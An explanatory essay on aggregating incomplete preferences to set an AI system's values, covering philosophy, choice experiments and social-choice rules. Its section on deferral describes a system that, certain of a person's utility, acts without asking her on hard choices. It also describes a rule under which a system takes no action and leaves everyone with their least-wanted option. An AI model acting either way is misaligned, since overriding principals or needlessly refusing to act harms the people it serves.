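# Combining incomparable and partially ordered preferences to set an AI system's values

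## What does it mean for options to be incomparable?

Preference aggregation is the task of turning several people's preferences into one ranking or one decision. Social choice theory has long studied this task, mostly for voting and public spending. Developers of AI systems now face it too, because a system that serves a family, a company or a town must act on the wishes of people who want different things. Many of the classical results assume that each person can rank every option against every other. People often can't, so a system that serves them has to work from rankings that leave some pairs of options unranked.

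Suppose a town has money for one small project and asks an AI system to recommend one. The options are a park (P), the same park with a bench (P+), longer library hours (L) and no change (N). The system should serve the preferences of three people, its principals. Ben ranks P+ first, then P, L and N. Chloe ranks L first, then P+, P and N. Ana prefers P+ to P and ranks N last. But the park is good for summer afternoons and the library for winter evenings, and she can't put either above the other. She still can't when the park has a bench.

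Theorists describe all three people with a single relation, x ≿ y, which means that a person considers x at least as good as y. If x ≿ y but not y ≿ x, the person prefers x. If both hold, the person is indifferent. If neither holds, x and y are incomparable for that person. *Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann, 2018), a mathematical classification of voting rules, states that exactly one of four relations holds between any two different options: x is preferred, y is preferred, the person is indifferent, or the options are incomparable.

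The relation is transitive if x ≿ z whenever x ≿ y and y ≿ z. It is complete if x ≿ y or y ≿ x for every pair, so that no pair is incomparable. Ben and Chloe have complete preferences. Ana's are transitive but incomplete, so they form a partial ranking. A completion of a partial ranking keeps all its comparisons and also ranks the pairs it left incomparable. Ana's has five completions: the library can go above both parks, level with P+, between the two, level with P, or below both. Ben's and Chloe's rankings are both among the five.

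Eisermann warns against treating incomparability as a kind of tie, because the two relations have different logic. Only indifference is transitive. Someone indifferent between tea and coffee, and between coffee and cocoa, is also indifferent between tea and cocoa. Ana, however, cannot compare P with L or L with P+, but she can easily compare P with P+.

### The small-improvement test

The example of Ana's bench shows how to tell indifference from incomparability. If she were indifferent between P and L, she would prefer P+ to L, because she prefers P+ to P. But she doesn't prefer P+ to L, so she isn't indifferent between P and L.

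In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang illustrates the small-improvement argument with desserts. A person tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the person may still find the pie neither tastier nor less tasty than the sorbet. If so, the original desserts were not equally tasty. Chang traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and notes that Leonard Savage had used related premises twenty years earlier as a behavioural test for telling preference from indifference. She also cites experimental work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make such judgements.

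The test shows nothing if the improvement is too slight to notice, so Chang advises making it bigger until the improved option is clearly better than the original. The improvement must also count towards what is being compared. Adding a dollar to one of two novels, for example, may change the question from literary merit to something else. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on the subject, Chang argues that every comparison needs a "covering value", a respect in which one thing is better than another. Apples and oranges seem incomparable until someone asks which is better for preventing scurvy. Many apparent cases of incomparability can be resolved in the same way, so before recording one for Ana, the system should check that she has a definite question in mind, such as which project would be better for the town.

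If the system ignores the test and stores her first "neither" as a tie between P and L, it will conclude that she prefers P+ to L, because she prefers P+ to P. She has denied that. Storing her second "neither" as a tie between P+ and L is worse, because the two ties together imply that P and P+ are tied, even though she prefers P+.

### Four ways to end up with a gap

The test shows that a gap exists but not where the gap came from, and very different situations produce the same partial ranking.

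Ben and Chloe both rank P+ above P and put N last, but they disagree about how the library compares with each park. For these two, the Pareto rule keeps only the rankings they share, so the result matches Ana's ranking for every pair. But Ben and Chloe can each compare all the options. Further reflection by Ben or more questions to Chloe won't fill the gaps in their shared ranking, so the town needs a rule for settling conflicts.

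Now suppose the system has only just met Ben. It has asked him whether he wants the bench and whether he would rather have any project than none. Its record of Ben is now also identical to Ana's ranking, although Ben has a complete preference and would state it if asked. One or two more questions would complete the record. The economists Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, make the same distinction between people who are intrinsically unable to rank some alternatives and people whose complete preferences an observer has only partly identified.

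A missing common scale is a separate problem. Suppose the system has Ben's and Chloe's full rankings, and even has evidence that Ben cares far more about getting some park than about the bench. It still can't determine whether Ben would gain more from P+ than Chloe would lose by giving up L. That requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that weighs one person's gain against another's. The system could use such a judgement to weigh their disagreement and perhaps resolve it, but doesn't need one where they agree.

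Mixing up these cases causes errors. If a system treats Ana as someone it hasn't finished questioning, it will keep asking until she says something to make it stop, then record that answer as her preference. If it mistakes Ben for Ana, it will leave open a matter that a single question could have settled. Most current methods can't represent any kind of gap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, fits a reward function to people's choices between outputs and then trains the model to earn high reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this and related methods assume that one number per outcome represents what people want, and therefore that their preferences are complete.

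### What is going on when one person cannot compare?

Philosophers disagree about Ana's condition even when nobody else is involved. On the most ordinary account, one of the two projects is better or they are equally good, and Ana doesn't know which. The best argument that there is always such a fact comes from language. "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better" sounds like a valid inference. If the two papers could be incomparable, it would be invalid, because the premise could be true while the conclusion was false. The pattern seems to hold for any comparative, even a made-up one. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue in *The case for comparability* that the best explanation is that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only possibilities. They accept that the small-improvement argument is valid but dispute its premises.

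Chang's argument against the ignorance explanation is that the chooser is the authority on some questions. You can't look up which dessert tastes better to you now, or whether a week of severe pain would be worse for you than a year of moderate headache. You can have all the information there is and still find neither option better. Other philosophers have challenged the linguistic argument itself. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to one set of arguments by Dorr and colleagues, which starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything not good. Even if the linguistic argument succeeded, it would only establish that some fact about the library and the park exists, without giving Ana or the system any way to find it.

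A second camp holds that the options really are incomparable, mainly because of an argument about trade-offs. Dorr and colleagues, who reject the argument, trace versions of it to Keynes, Amartya Sen and Derek Parfit. Parfit's example is two painful ordeals, one longer and the other more intense. Judging which is worse would require an exchange rate between length and intensity, and no rate is better justified than those close to it. The same goes for play space and reading hours. The small-improvement argument then rules out the remaining possibility, that the options are equal.

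Chang thinks this proves too much. People reason about hard choices between careers or cities, and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one option. She argues that if the options were truly incomparable, people couldn't use reason to decide between them. They could only "plump" for one, which she distinguishes from picking between two options known to be equal. John Broome, who is also unsympathetic to this kind of incomparability, denies that a rational choice requires a reason to favour one option. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he recalls Buridan's ass, which died because it had no reason to favour either of its two options, and writes that this was a failure of the ass's rationality, not a consequence of it.

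Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity. She distinguishes the relations by whether the difference in value between two options is zero and whether it favours one of them. When one option is better, the difference is not zero and favours that option. When they are equally good, the difference is zero and favours neither. When they are on a par, the difference is not zero but still favours neither. She argues for parity from cases close to the hard ones. A thimbleful of sorbet is plainly a lesser pleasure than a generous slice of pie, so the two kinds of pleasure can be compared. A proper bowl of sorbet is "in the same neighborhood" as the pie, which means that they differ in quality but neither is better. The account's strength is that it explains why Ana agonises over her choice when she would happily toss a coin between two identical benches. Chang holds that a person choosing between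 options on a par can give herself new reasons for one by committing to it, and she has since applied this idea to the design of AI systems. In the terminology of partial rankings, options on a par still count as incomparable, since neither is at least as good as the other.

Broome explains incomparability as vagueness. "Redder than" is a vague relation. If we compare a reddish orange with colours ranging from red to bluish purple, then for some colours in the middle of the range it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that they are redder than the orange. Broome thinks "better than" is vague in the same way. He supposes that a vague word has many admissible sharpenings, or precise meanings, and that a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. Ana's five completions can serve as the sharpenings here. P+ is better than P on all five, but L is better than P+ on some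 and worse on others. The bench improves the park slightly, but the park stays within a wide borderline zone, so the improvement does not settle how it compares with L.

Broome once based this view on what he called the collapsing principle. It says that if X is definitely not better than Y, and Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. If that were right, no pair could be definitely unranked. Luke Elson found a counterexample, which Broome now accepts. Elson wants to holiday in a large country and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Applying the principle to France and Ireland implies that France is definitely large, but applying it to France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* concludes that the principle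 is false if there are any borderline cases and empty if there are none. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) had already shown how a formal model can include both vague comparisons and genuine gaps. The view survives without the principle, and Elson himself defends it that way in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

Broome now relies more on a puzzle about successive choices. In the town example, Ana may have P+ or L on Monday, and takes L. On Tuesday the bench is no longer on offer, but she may swap L for P, and she does. She didn't take the worse option on either day, yet she has ended up with P when she could have had P+, so something seems to have gone wrong. Vagueness can explain what went wrong. Each of the five completions puts P+ above L or L above P, so on every completion one of her two choices was a mistake, even though nothing determines which. Broome finds no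 equally good explanation for people who believe in definite gaps. They can answer that she made no mistake on either day, which is what Broome used to think. Chang objects to the vagueness view for a different reason. If it were merely indeterminate which option is better, she argues, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, and hard choices would not be hard.

None of these arguments is decisive, but a system can store Ana's ranking before philosophers settle the question. The accounts differ on what to do next. If Ana is ignorant, the system might help her find out more, whereas under parity, more facts about the library could leave her ranking unchanged.

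### Putting numbers on a partial ranking

A utility function assigns a number to each option. If the function is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters, so giving Ben's P+, P, L and N the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 means the same as giving them 100, 99, 5 and 0. In a cardinal function, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too. The second set of values would then mean that the bench matters little to Ben compared with the difference between a park and the library. Temperature in Celsius is cardinal in this sense, because the zero and the size of a degree are conventions but the ratio of one temperature difference to another is not.

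Chang uses "incommensurable" only for things that no common unit can measure, and argues that such things may still be comparable. For example, no unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly adds more to a life.

However one reads the numbers, a single function can't represent Ana. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so one function always yields a complete ranking. The remedy is to use a set of functions and let them vote under a unanimity rule. Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) is an early study of what remains of utility theory for people like her. In a multi-utility representation, with U as the set of functions,

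x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

For Ana, two functions are enough:

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| P+ (park with bench) | 3 | 2 |
| P (park) | 2 | 1 |
| L (library hours) | 1 | 3 |
| N (no change) | 0 | 0 |

Both functions rank P+ above P and rank N last, so Ana does too. They disagree about L and P, and about L and P+, so she has no preference within either pair. Adding weighted averages of u₁ and u₂ to the set doesn't change her preferences, because whenever the two functions agree, their averages agree with them. As the weight on u₁ rises from zero to one, the averages produce the five completions in turn. The library starts above both parks, ties with P+ at one third, falls between the parks, ties with P at two thirds, and ends below both.

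The same idea covers lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on chance. If p(x) is the probability that lottery p gives to outcome x, then

p ≿ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

Each function gives every lottery an expected utility, and the person has a preference between two lotteries only where all the functions agree. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences over lotteries have this form if they satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility other than completeness and the set of prizes meets a technical condition. The axioms include transitivity, independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order) and a continuity condition. The set of functions is also unique in a well-defined sense. Danan and colleagues add that, for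 a finite list of outcomes, a person who satisfies the axioms has complete preferences exactly when a single function is enough to represent them.

With lotteries, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter. Suppose Ana can choose between P for certain and a coin toss between P+ and L. The toss is worth 2 by u₁, the same as P, and 2.5 by u₂, where P is worth only 1. So she prefers the toss to P, although she cannot compare P with L, one of the toss's two possible results. If the library's score in u₁ is lowered from 1 to 0.5, her ranking of the four projects stays the same, but the toss is now worth 1.75 by u₁, less than P, so she can no longer rank the toss against P.

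Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention giving each option a vector of numbers or an interval, instead of using a set of utility functions. For four options, the vectors amount to the rows of the table. Intervals would work for Ana's current options, because a wide interval for the library could overlap the narrow ones for both parks. They would fail if the town also offered slightly longer library hours, L+, which she preferred to L but could not compare with either park. If P+ overlapped L and P overlapped L+, at least one of the improved options would also have to overlap its own original, so the intervals would not show that she preferred the improvement. Two utility functions can represent all of these preferences.

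The formula doesn't record where the functions came from. The columns u₁ and u₂ could be two ways of weighing play space against reading hours that Ana can't decide between. They could also be two guesses about a resident whom the system has barely questioned, or the settled preferences of Ben and Chloe. The set U is the same in each case, so the system has to store the source of the functions separately to determine whether to leave the choice to Ana, ask another question or arbitrate between neighbours.

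## What happens when people who cannot compare two options are made to choose?

If the town's system shows Ana the park and the library and accepts only "park" or "library" as an answer, she will pick one, and her answer won't show that she couldn't compare them. Economists have the same problem in the laboratory, because most choice experiments require people to pick something. To find out whether preferences are incomplete, they have had to invent ways for people to decline to choose, and then show that the people who decline are neither indifferent nor careless.

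### Experiments that let people decline

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked participants to choose between lotteries but let them postpone the choice at a small cost. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay, since either lottery will do. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found preferences "significantly incomplete" by this test. This inference depends on why people pay, because someone who can rank the lotteries today might still pay to keep both available in case their taste changes.

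In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl looked for gaps in people's preferences when the odds are unknown. About half of their participants chose in a way that conflicts with two assumptions taken together: that preferences are complete, and that mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff leaves their order unchanged. Either assumption could be false, so they designed a second task to separate them. Another published abstract of the article makes the stronger claim that about half of the participants fit a variant of Truman Bewley's model, in which a person has several probability estimates in mind and prefers one gamble to another only if all the estimates favour it. According to this abstract, choice mistakes and intransitive indifference can't explain the pattern.

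In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. They report that most of those who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly because they hesitated, not because their choices contradicted each other. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of these people's behaviour better than a model of fully rational choice. This helps to distinguish incomplete preferences from random error, because a merely careless person should also contradict herself when she does choose.

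In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 online participants to compare pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them. They answered 50 questions this way and the same 50 when they had to rank one gamble higher. To encourage honesty, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn each person's tastes from the four-option answers, ignoring every "don't know", and use those tastes to pick a gamble for that person.

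"Don't know" made up only about 3% of all answers. The 39% of participants who used it at least once chose it for about 7% of their answers.

Several checks suggest that people understood the difference between "don't know" and "the same". When comparing a gamble with itself, 93% called the two the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti then hid some of the payoffs from 200 new participants. When each gamble paid $14 or an unknown amount, and the two unknown amounts differed, 36% answered "don't know". When the unknown amount was identical on both sides and the known amounts were $14 and $8, 94% had a strict preference, so missing information alone didn't make people answer "don't know". In the main experiment, the pairs of gambles that people couldn't rank also differed more in their payoffs than the pairs they called the same.

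One of the checks is weak because it doesn't distinguish incomparability from indifference. If someone can't compare a gamble with a reference gamble, they shouldn't prefer the reference to an improved version of the first gamble that pays more whatever happens. Among the strict preferences that participants gave in such cases, 87% favored the improved gamble, but the figure was 89% when they had called the original gambles equal. The check also leaves out the case that would help distinguish the two, in which a person still can't compare the improved option with the alternative, as in the example of Ana's bench.

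Noise is harder to rule out. Where participants had stated a strict preference, they chose the opposite gamble 14% of the time when they had to pick one. Nielsen and Rigotti read these reversals as signs of gaps in preferences that people hadn't noticed or reported. 95% of participants had at least one reversal, but someone who slipped at random on one question in twenty would have a better than 90% chance of at least one in fifty questions. The reversals also clustered on the questions where other people most often answered "don't know". This is stronger evidence of gaps, although hard questions might also produce more slips. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they meet the same risky problem again, and that researchers often take this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. A reversal alone doesn't show which of the three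 properties is missing.

The results of these experiments differ partly because "about half" is a share of people, while 3% is a share of comparisons. Researchers also disagree about the cause. In Bewley's model, people can't compare some options because their beliefs about the odds are imprecise. Nielsen and Rigotti found that 43% of the participants who were unsure of the odds used "don't know", but so did 36% of those who were sure. When they told about 300 new participants the exact odds, 37% still used it. They conclude that imprecise tastes matter more than imprecise beliefs. If the same is true of Ana, leaflets about the library's opening hours won't help her much.

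### Why a tie button is not enough

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, write that developers generally collect preference data for AI systems without letting people say that two answers are incomparable. Adding a "tie" button wouldn't solve this, because a system that learns scores from comparisons will take a tie as evidence that the two options deserve the same score. As the bench example showed, recording both of Ana's gaps as ties contradicts her preference for P+ over P. The scores that best fit all three answers would understate the value of the bench, even though that was the only part of the comparison she was sure about.

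A "cannot say" button avoids this if the system ignores the answer, as Nielsen and Rigotti's algorithm did. But the system can still end up ranking the two options based on the person's other answers. One version of the algorithm used those answers to estimate a single number for each person's aversion to risk, then used that number to rank every pair of gambles, including those the person had declined to rank. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that this procedure forces preferences to be complete when it picks the gamble to pay out. A system that skipped Ana's question about the park and the library would likewise end up with a score for each.

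To preserve incomparability, the system has to learn more than one utility function. Benavoli and colleagues show how to do this using a simulated person who has two hidden utilities and marks which options in a set she would keep. Given options labelled 2.8 and 6.8, she keeps only 6.8, which is better on both utilities. Given 5.2 and 6.8, she keeps both, because each is better on one utility. From 100 such choices, a statistical model recovered both utilities, up to changes of scale that don't affect the choices.

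The method works partly because Benavoli and colleagues assume that no two options have exactly the same utility. Without that assumption, keeping both options could also mean that they are equally good. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment on this ambiguity using riskless choices. Participants could select several options from each menu, in treatments with and without forced choice. The researchers tested whether each person's selections fitted one of three models of stable preferences, which allow for indifference, an inability to compare options, or both. For nearly 60% of participants, one of the models explained the selections well, usually with a single best-fitting preference relation, and indifference was typically noticeable. A person's selections across many menus can therefore show whether they keep both options because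 they are indifferent or because they cannot compare them.

Even an explicit "cannot say" can have different causes. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a person with a single utility function who can't detect small differences. She declines to choose when two options are nearly equal in value, whereas a person with two utilities may decline because each option is much better on one of them. Improving one option enough for the difference to be noticeable would let the first person choose, but the improvement might have to be very large before Ana could. Nielsen and Rigotti's finding about distant gambles seems to fit conflicting utilities better, although two gambles with very different payoffs can still be close in value.

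### How a rational person comes to look noisy

Benavoli and colleagues assume that when Ana is forced to choose, she combines her two utilities into one, giving weight w to u₁ and 1 − w to u₂, and picks the option with the higher total. Their model draws a new w for each forced choice from a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, with mean t and strength s. The weight varies less when s is larger.

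Let d₁ be the amount by which option x beats option y on u₁, and d₂ the same for u₂. Ana picks x when wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂ is positive. On average this total equals td₁ + (1 − t)d₂. It varies because w varies, and it varies more when d₁ and d₂ are far apart, since shifting weight from one utility to the other then makes more difference. When s is large, the probability that she picks x is approximately

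Φ( [td₁ + (1 − t)d₂] / (τ|d₁ − d₂|) ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s,

and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given number.

With a mean weight of 0.6 and a strength of 25, τ is about 0.098. If x is better than y by 2 on u₁ and worse by 2 on u₂, the average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. The denominator is 0.098 × 4, or about 0.39, so the probability that Ana picks x is Φ(1.02), about 85%. If x is instead better by 0.4 on both utilities, the average gap is still 0.4, but Ana picks x every time because every possible weight gives that same gap. The formula can't be applied directly in this case because its denominator is zero.

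Standard training methods can't reproduce this difference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the gap in utility. A gap of 0.4 gives x a probability of about 60% in both pairs. Changing the scale of the utilities doesn't help, because equal gaps still give equal probabilities. If the system is fitted to Ana's actual answers, it will conclude that x beats y by much more in the easy comparison than in the hard one, even though the gap is the same when calculated with her average weight.

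People's forced choices can also be consistent even when their preferences are incomplete. With the scores for Ana's four projects from the previous section and the same mean and strength, she picks L over P about 75% of the time, P+ over L more than 99% of the time, and P+ over P every time. From these answers the system would probably conclude that she ranks P+ first, then L, then P. That ranking is one of her five completions, but it isn't her preference. If her weight were perfectly steady, she would never reverse a choice, and her forced answers would look exactly like those of someone who could compare everything.

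Because she draws a new weight for each comparison, she can occasionally pick L over P+ and then P over L. Together with her preference for the bench, these choices form a cycle. Nielsen and Rigotti found many more violations of transitivity when people had to choose, and indifference and incompleteness together could explain about a third of them. This fits the model, but the experiment didn't test whether people draw random weights.

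### When should the system leave the choice to her?

Benavoli and colleagues built the model to study when an AI system should defer to a person. They start from the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a system can carry out a proposal x, keep the status quo y, or let the person decide. The system's only goal is to maximize the person's utility.

With a single utility, whether the system should defer depends on whether the person chooses reliably and whether the system is sure what she wants. If she is reliable and the system is unsure, deferring is always at least as good as acting, because she will pick whichever option turns out to be better. If the system is already sure, deferring to a reliable person is exactly as good as acting, and any drawback to asking makes it worse. If she makes mistakes and the system is sure, it should never defer.

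The last case is the dangerous one for Ana. Suppose the system has her average weight and sets the value of y at zero. In the comparison with differences of +2 and −2, carrying out x is worth 0.4, but deferring to Ana is worth only about 0.34, because she picks x 85% of the time. The system therefore carries out x without asking her, treating the other 15% of her choices as mistakes. They are mistakes only when judged by an average weight that she has never endorsed. Where x is better by 0.4 on both utilities, she always picks x, so the system loses nothing by asking. The system therefore has a reason to bypass Ana only on the choice she finds hard.

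Uncertainty can make deferring worth more than acting. Suppose the system thinks x is equally likely to be better than y by 1.4 or worse by 0.6, and expects Ana to pick the better option 85% of the time in either case. Acting is still worth 0.4 on average, but deferring is now worth about 0.55. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't rely on a single best estimate of what someone wants. In 1,000 simulations of the game with one utility, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a system that relied on a single estimate never deferred.

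Benavoli and colleagues' other remedy is to let the person report that two options are incomparable. The system then keeps both utilities and ranks one action above another only when the utilities allow it. The person keeps the status quo unless x is better. They prove that if the person is rational, deferring is then never dominated, whether or not the system is certain.

"Never dominated" is a weaker guarantee than it may sound, because it lets the system defer but doesn't require it to. With differences of +2 and −2, acting gives Ana +2 on one utility and −2 on the other, while deferring leaves both at zero, so neither result beats the other. Benavoli and colleagues say that in such cases the system remains undecided and takes no action. That is an additional rule for incomparable actions, and it can do harm. If the town's system did nothing because P and L were incomparable, it would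 leave everyone with N, which all three residents rank last.

### Are forced choices flawed from the start?

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the current procedure for aligning AI systems is "flawed from the start" because developers make people choose. The model supports a narrower claim. Forced answers can hide a person's inability to compare two options, and a system that treats those answers as noisy reports of a single utility may override the person for a bad reason. However, the result about overriding applies only if the system is certain of the person's utility. A system that learns from the same forced answers but remains uncertain may still defer to the person.

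The damage done by forced choices also depends on how often people can't compare the options. Nielsen and Rigotti think that in simple experiments like theirs, forced choices probably approximate people's tastes "relatively well", since only about 3% of comparisons produced a "don't know". They expect more trouble in complicated settings. When they hid payoffs or wrote them as tangled formulas, 76% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, and about half did so on each of the two most complex questions. Two long chatbot answers can differ in accuracy, tone and usefulness, so the rate for them may well be higher than 3%, though we can't determine how much higher from a gambling experiment.

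The model also leaves out that people may learn their own preferences as they choose. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* reports some evidence that people who had to choose did so without new outside information, and that the gap in consistency between them and people who could defer narrowed during the experiment. A late answer may therefore record a preference that didn't exist when the questions began. Whether the system should count it depends on whether Ana would stand by it afterwards.

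The objection is strongest when the system has only one answer to each question. If Ana chooses the library once, the system can't tell whether she prefers it or happened to draw a low weight that day. Pooling answers from many people, which Wojtowicz and colleagues describe as standard practice, doesn't solve the problem. If a quarter of the answers favour the park over the library, a quarter of the residents may firmly prefer the park, or every resident may be like Ana and pick it a quarter of the time. Asking the same people again would help tell these cases apart, because firm supporters of the park should repeat their answer, but letting people say "I can't compare these" would be quicker.

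## How much does agreement among the principals settle?

The town's system can start with the comparisons nobody disputes. The Pareto rule ranks x above y if every principal considers x at least as good as y and at least one of them prefers it. Where principals conflict, the rule leaves the pair incomparable. The group's ranking is therefore the intersection of the individual rankings, meaning that it contains x ≿ y exactly when every individual ranking does. If the individual rankings are transitive, so is their intersection, and the rule never produces a cycle.

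The rule settles four of the six pairs for all three residents, as it does for Ben and Chloe alone, and leaves open how the library compares with each park. P+ beats P, and every other option beats N, so the system can drop P and N without taking anyone's side. P+ and L are undominated, since no option beats either of them.

Most familiar rules would give the same verdicts. *Ordering by Unanimity* (2026), a study of how software applications could jointly decide the order of transactions, notes that majority voting and even dictatorship follow any order on which everyone agrees. Each such rule adds to unanimity a way of handling the pairs that unanimity leaves open. A richer rule can change whose preference prevails in a conflict, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

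### When one principal has no opinion

Ana's gaps made no difference above, because Ben and Chloe already disagreed about both pairs. Suppose Chloe moves away. Ben prefers P+ to L and Ana can't compare them, so the Pareto rule still leaves the pair unranked. It seems natural to treat Ana as abstaining and let Ben decide.

As a general policy this fails. Sakamoto (2025), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, considers a very cautious version: x beats y if all principals but one prefer x, and the last one doesn't prefer y. Even this can produce a cycle. For three people and six options, his proof comes down to these preferences:

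| Person | Ranks, from best to worst | Can't compare with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D, E | F |
| Second | E, F, A, B, C | D |
| Third | C, D, E, F, A | B |

The first two people prefer A to B, and the third can't compare them, so A beats B. In the same way, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E, E beats F, and F beats A. Every option loses to another, so there is no best one to recommend. In Sakamoto's main setting, comparisons are missing because a person doesn't exist in some of the outcomes, but he notes that the problem extends to incomplete preferences. To avoid the cycle, he writes, the group has to give some people "a kind of veto power" when they can't compare two options, and the Pareto rule gives everyone that power.

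*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) argues, conversely, that the usual Pareto condition ignores agreements that include unexpressed opinions. It proposes a companion condition that respects these agreements, but shows that this condition leads to a severe impossibility result for combining people's tastes, even when they share the same beliefs.

### How quickly agreement runs out

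Agreement on four pairs out of six is a lot. As a baseline, suppose each principal ranks the options randomly and independently, without ties. Each of the other principals then has an even chance of sharing the first principal's preference between any two options. All n principals therefore agree on a given pair with probability 2^(1−n), which is 25% for three principals and about 0.2% for ten. With 100 options, there are 4,950 pairs, and ten principals would agree on about ten of them.

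A system that needs one good option can live without most of the pairs, so the number of undominated options matters more. With two principals, we can go down the first one's ranking from the top. The option in place i is undominated if the second principal prefers it to all i − 1 options above it, and the chance of that is 1/i. For 100 options, the expected number is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2.

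A third principal changes the chance at each place. The option in place i now survives if it is undominated among the first i options in the two remaining rankings. If E(n, m) is the expected number of undominated options for n principals and m options, then

E(n, m) = E(n − 1, 1)/1 + E(n − 1, 2)/2 + … + E(n − 1, m)/m, with E(1, m) = 1.

This rearranges a formula from Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*. It gives the last column below.

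| Principals | Share of pairs agreed | Expected undominated options out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 25% | 14.3 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 27.9 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 43.9 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 93.8 |

Two or three principals can still shorten a long list of options considerably, but ten can hardly shorten it at all. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, find that domination almost disappears at about 2 log₂ m principals for m options. For 100 options, that is 13 or 14 principals, with only about one option still dominated on average. Doubling the number of options raises this threshold by only two principals.

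Real preferences are seldom independent. *A Survey of Skyline Query Processing* (2017), which covers database searches for items that no other item beats on every attribute, notes that the standard estimate of how many items remain assumes that the attributes are statistically independent. If people judge options partly by the same standards, agreement falls more slowly as principals are added. Suppose that each principal has a 90% chance of following a common ranking on any given pair, independently of the others. Three principals then agree on 73% of pairs, and ten agree on about 35%, compared with 0.2% if their rankings were random. But fifty agree on only about 0.5%.

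Agreement settles less when the principals' interests are opposed. According to *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009), the number of undominated options grows like the logarithm of the number of options when two rankings are roughly independent, but it can grow like the square root when they are negatively related. If one principal's ranking is exactly the reverse of another's, every option is undominated.

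The rate of agreement also depends on which options are on the list. P+ is P with something added that all three residents like, so they were bound to agree that P+ is better than P. If the town added ten pointless projects to the list, the rate of agreement would rise, but the town would be no closer to choosing between P+ and L.

### Letting a few principals dissent

A single dissenter can break full unanimity, which is a reason to relax the requirement a little. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) relaxes it with a dissent threshold τ, which is at least zero and less than one half. The method may place x above y only if the share of principals who don't prefer x to y is at most τ. At zero, everyone must prefer x, while at 0.2, up to one principal in five may disagree. If the threshold were one half or more, a pair could qualify in both directions.

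The method sorts the options into tiers. Every option in a higher tier ranks above every option in a lower one, and options in the same tier are incomparable. To build the tiers, the method takes each ordered pair of options (x, y) and counts the principals who don't prefer y to x. If they make up more than a fraction τ of the group, it draws an arrow from x to y, meaning that y can't rank above x. It then puts two options in the same tier if each can be reached from the other along the arrows, and orders the tiers so that every arrow between tiers points down.

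The method deals with cycles the same way. If the arrows run from A to B to C and back to A, none of the three can go above another, so they must share a tier. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that the result contains more comparisons than any other tiered ranking within the threshold.

The method records a missing answer as zero, the same code it uses for indifference, and counts it as dissent from either order. Any comparison that survives will therefore hold whatever the missing answers turn out to be. This caution is sensible for Ben when the system has only just met him, but for Ana it is permanent because no later answer is coming.

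In the town example, the Pareto rule ranks P+ above P because everyone prefers it, but the tiers lose this ranking if the system records Ana's gaps as zeros. There are then arrows in both directions between L and P+, and between L and P. Because tiers make incomparability transitive, all three projects end up in one tier, above N, at every permitted threshold. Without the library on the list, the method would have put P+ above P. Adding an option can merge tiers in this way, but it can never reverse a comparison or split a tier. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

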